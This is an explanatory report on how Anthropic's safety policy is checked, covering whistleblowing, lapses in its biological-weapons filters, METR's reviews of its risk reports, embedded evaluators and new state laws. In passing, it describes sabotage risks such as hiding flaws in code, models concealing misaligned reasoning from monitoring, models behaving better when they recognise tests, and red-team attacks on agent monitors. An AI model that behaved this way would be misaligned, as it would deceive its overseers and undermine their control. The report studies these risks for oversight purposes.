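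Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation for people who report. It can still ask employees to sign non-disparagement clauses, which restrict criticism of the company, but these must not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses exist.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated version of its detailed reporting policy, which it had introduced internally the month before. The update added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Being able to ask could be important because much of the Responsible Scaling Policy depends on phrases such as "major role" and "significantly redacted", and an employee may well be unsure whether there is anything to report.

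As of late May 2026, Anthropic's public page of policy updates listed no staff reports or investigation results. That could mean nobody had reported a serious breach, or that Anthropic had confirmed one and chosen not to publish it. Outsiders can't tell which, because public notice is optional.

### The shortfalls of 2024

Anthropic has disclosed some failures on its own initiative. When it released version 2.0 in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the requirements:

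- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without formally amending the policy.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts.
- In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy called for.

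Anthropic itself found these problems and judged that they posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for the late evaluations. The weak testing methods matter more, because a model that performs below its real ability in testing can appear safely below a threshold when it isn't. Anthropic said its internal report on the model had disclosed the limitations, and that it thought a substantial underestimate of the model's ability was unlikely.

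Anthropic more or less conceded that it had broken the policy, except on the placeholder tasks, where it said the old text was ambiguous. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed buffer. There were arguments for both changes, but they also meant that two of the shortfalls could not recur in the same form.

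### The missing biological-weapons filters

Anthropic disclosed a much more serious failure in August 2026. From May 2025, when it first released models with ASL-3 protections, until April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

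The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. According to The Next Web, the setting turned off the blocking and logging of suspicious traffic, so nothing reached Anthropic's reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

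Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and serious help with a biological weapon would probably take weeks of repeated contact. That is a fair argument, but in the check, staff did not read most of the 378 transcripts from red-teaming. Anthropic itself thought that a red-teaming job would have given an attacker the access they needed, and that attacker's transcripts would have been among those 378. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that the incident was not minor, whatever the outcome, because the failure also stopped its own logging.

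Neither that commentary nor The Next Web identifies who found the gap. In a separate incident on the same platforms, an outsider's tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which the contractors could use without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

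There is a strong case that the missing filters broke the policy, at least until February 2026. The rules at the time allowed lighter safeguards for safety testing and for sufficiently trusted users, but still required a combination of access controls and monitoring. Anthropic had some access controls, though many vendors' screening was weak, and the monitoring that should have caught suspicious requests was off. It is less clear whether the missing filters violate version 3.0. Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but it may depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy deviations. Neither account includes a finding by Anthropic on whether it had complied.

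The gap also undermined an earlier decision. While the filters were still off, the February 2026 Risk Report rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low because it did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised that rating to low. The CEO and the RSO had the authority to judge whether the risk was acceptable, but they were relying on safeguards that were not running for 50,000 people. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

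## How outsiders check the policy and what they have found

Outside experts can review the reasoning in a Risk Report, a third party can check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, research and advocacy groups can grade the RSP, and governments can enforce laws that cover some of the same ground.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | What the checker sees | Who can redact | After a bad result |
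| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| External review of a Risk Report | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Nearly the whole report | Anthropic, for confidential information | Bad publicity; no duty to change anything |
| Procedural compliance review | Anthropic | The policy doesn't specify | The policy doesn't specify | The policy doesn't specify |
| Outside rating | The group doing the rating | Mostly public documents | Nobody, though Anthropic decides what to publish | Bad publicity |
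| Law | Legislators, who assign enforcement to officials | Documents and incident reports that the law requires | The company, within legal limits | Possible fines |

The RSP does not let any outside checker block a release.

### The rules for external review

Under version 3.4, Anthropic must get an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model (one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold) and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, so that readers can't meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The CEO, the RSO, the Board and the Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

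A review that the Trust requests can cover all or part of a Risk Report. It may be public or private, and the policy doesn't specify who decides which.

The policy's table of company plans also mentions external review by at least one "disinterested" party when the automated research threshold is reached. However, according to a footnote, the table only summarizes commitments made elsewhere, so it probably doesn't require a review after a finding like November's, which did not concern a particular model.

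Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the Board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and must know how such tests can give misleading results, for example when a model pretends to share its developer's aims. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies.

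Neither the reviewing organization, nor the individual reviewers, nor anyone above them in the organization can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also can't have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The policy defines this as a family relationship, a romantic relationship or a shared home, so it doesn't cover friendship.

Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the Board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. It can withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not material that is merely sensitive. Several reviewers may split the report if at least one sees each section. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints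 about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

On this timetable, reviewers usually start after the CEO and the RSO have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having reviews finished before the Board and the Trust consider a report. It wants reviewers' judgments to "carry significant weight" with the public and its staff, but describes the practice as an experiment and doesn't promise to act on the findings.

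### METR's first three reviews

METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. The first, which predates these rules, covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that report "as practice" for possible future duties under the RSP. They argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

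For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, an unredacted internal critique, test data and written answers, and let METR interview key employees. METR also sent a checklist of assumptions for Anthropic to confirm, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

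METR agreed that the risk was low. It mainly objected to the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, which monitoring of its written reasoning could miss. But it considered this unlikely and did not think it created a significant sabotage risk.

The review improved the public document. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones. METR found the redactions reasonable. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of some of the redacted evidence about how its models differed. But METR admitted that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

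In March 2026 METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again working from an unredacted copy. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR worried that the model might recognize tests and behave better during them. Anthropic's alignment assessment had also missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected it might have missed more.

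Later that month METR tested some of the safeguards directly. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

The May 2026 review, which covered the automated research section of Anthropic's first Risk Report from February, was harsher. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in its argument it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

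METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low, and that on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests had since indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but does not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

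Both spring reviews relied partly on evidence from after the model's release. METR wrote in March that its confidence came partly from the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence that the model was safe enough, but it did not exist when executives approved the release.

### The October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight".

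The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic withheld from the public also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

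This is probably METR's most worrying verdict, even though METR agreed with Anthropic's rating. If models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the case that they are safe. Anthropic might also keep rating the risk low after it has risen if the methods can't detect the increase.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments. A right to veto is hard to reconcile with the policy's promise that reviewers can publish freely, except for confidential information. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced better access in October, and METR expected different terms in future.

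The review came out more than nine weeks after Anthropic published the report, and METR's separate review of the automated research section took almost twelve. The 30-day target may not have applied, because Anthropic had not concluded that any of the models was highly capable. The delay still limits what such reviews can do. By October, METR had done pre-release testing of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, while its reviewers were still assessing the mid-July models.

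### The November study and its redactions

METR had much better access for its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

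The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

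Readers could see the conclusions, but METR said Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is plausible, since rivals would want evidence of how a company speeds up its research, and helping them speed up could itself be dangerous.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together, so publishing everything might not have settled the matter. Still, more experts should see evidence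 this ambiguous, and here the public had to rely on the judgment of one small team.

Ajeya Cotra had warned about this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that talk of "auditing" AI companies was getting ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardized claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. METR has no equivalent of the accepted rules that financial auditors check accounts against, so it has to judge both Anthropic's evidence and what would count as enough evidence.

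### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, a METR team had begun to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six members had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

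Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings but gave up the power to block a report, as Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

Embedding evaluators in the company could fix a basic weakness of the earlier reviews. Someone who reads only a Risk Report can spot a bad argument but may be unable to tell what the report leaves out. For example, even a careful reader of the February Risk Report would have had little reason to ask about the missing biological-weapons filters. METR's reviews also dealt with misalignment and automated research, not biological weapons. Embedded evaluators could have checked whether the filters were running, provided someone had thought to ask them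 to.

The blogger SE Gyges thinks the arrangement can't work because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. Gyges made this argument in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a month before Anthropic announced the terms.

Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for financial auditors applied. The RSP's rules are looser because they don't cover friendships or shared offices. Holden Karnofsky, who had earlier worked with METR to develop the idea behind the RSP, also co-wrote the first sabotage report METR reviewed.

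METR does not depend on Anthropic's money. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. But AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access and free use of their models, and it could not do this kind of review without their cooperation. This hasn't made METR timid so far, since an evaluator trying to please Anthropic would hardly have written the reviews of May and October 2026, although METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating both times.

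Gyges's point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic likened the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Giving up the veto makes it harder to suppress a particular finding, but METR still can't order Anthropic to fix anything. Staffing is also a concern, since six people can inspect only a small part of the work at a company Anthropic's size.

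### Checking whether Anthropic followed its own rules

About once a year, Anthropic must commission a third party to carry out a narrower check, the procedural compliance review. The reviewer assesses whether Anthropic kept the policy's main procedural commitments, not whether its decisions were good.

Such a review could still be useful, because outsiders cannot see many of these steps. They don't know whether the Board received its quarterly updates on suspected breaches, whether the Trust got its regular briefings, or whether at least 200 employees received the unredacted Risk Report, as version 3.4 requires. A reviewer with the right documents could answer these questions fairly quickly. The review would also be well suited to finding failures like the late evaluations of 2024.

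The review would be less likely to find something like the missing filters, because a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had described its safeguards and reported the deviations it knew about, without discovering that one of them was switched off.

This review also has far fewer rules than reviews of Risk Reports. The policy doesn't give the Trust a say in choosing the reviewer, and its detailed ban on conflicts of interest applies only to reviewers of Risk Reports. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the result either, so it could fail a review without the public finding out.

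### Ratings and public criticism

Groups such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute grade AI companies' safety policies or practices. They choose their own criteria and don't need Anthropic's permission to publish, so they can be blunt without losing access. They can also compare companies, which a review of one company's Risk Report doesn't do. But they mostly have to work from what companies disclose, so they might not notice if a company with a well-written policy had poor safeguards.

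Individual critics have the same problem, but the public reports still contain much for them to examine. The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* noted that the August report ran to 186 pages. Mowshowitz discussed a series of problems from it, including unrestricted AI agents with unmonitored access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Readers knew about these problems because Anthropic had published them. Ratings and criticism can discourage Anthropic from disclosing failures, so critics who want more disclosure have some reason to judge a failure less harshly when a company admits it than when it hides it.

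### What the law can enforce

Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide whether each leading developer's safety arguments are adequate. No law yet requires this, but several now require some of the things Anthropic does voluntarily.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek fines if one of them fails to follow its own framework. Anthropic's SB 53 framework is separate from the RSP, so breaking the RSP is not in itself a breach of SB 53. The same conduct could breach both, for instance if Anthropic had made a similar promise in its SB 53 framework.

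New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

Illinois goes further on outside checks. Its SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's Board could vote to remove the compliance review from the RSP, but not an audit required by law.

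The federal commitment is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before those standards are in place.
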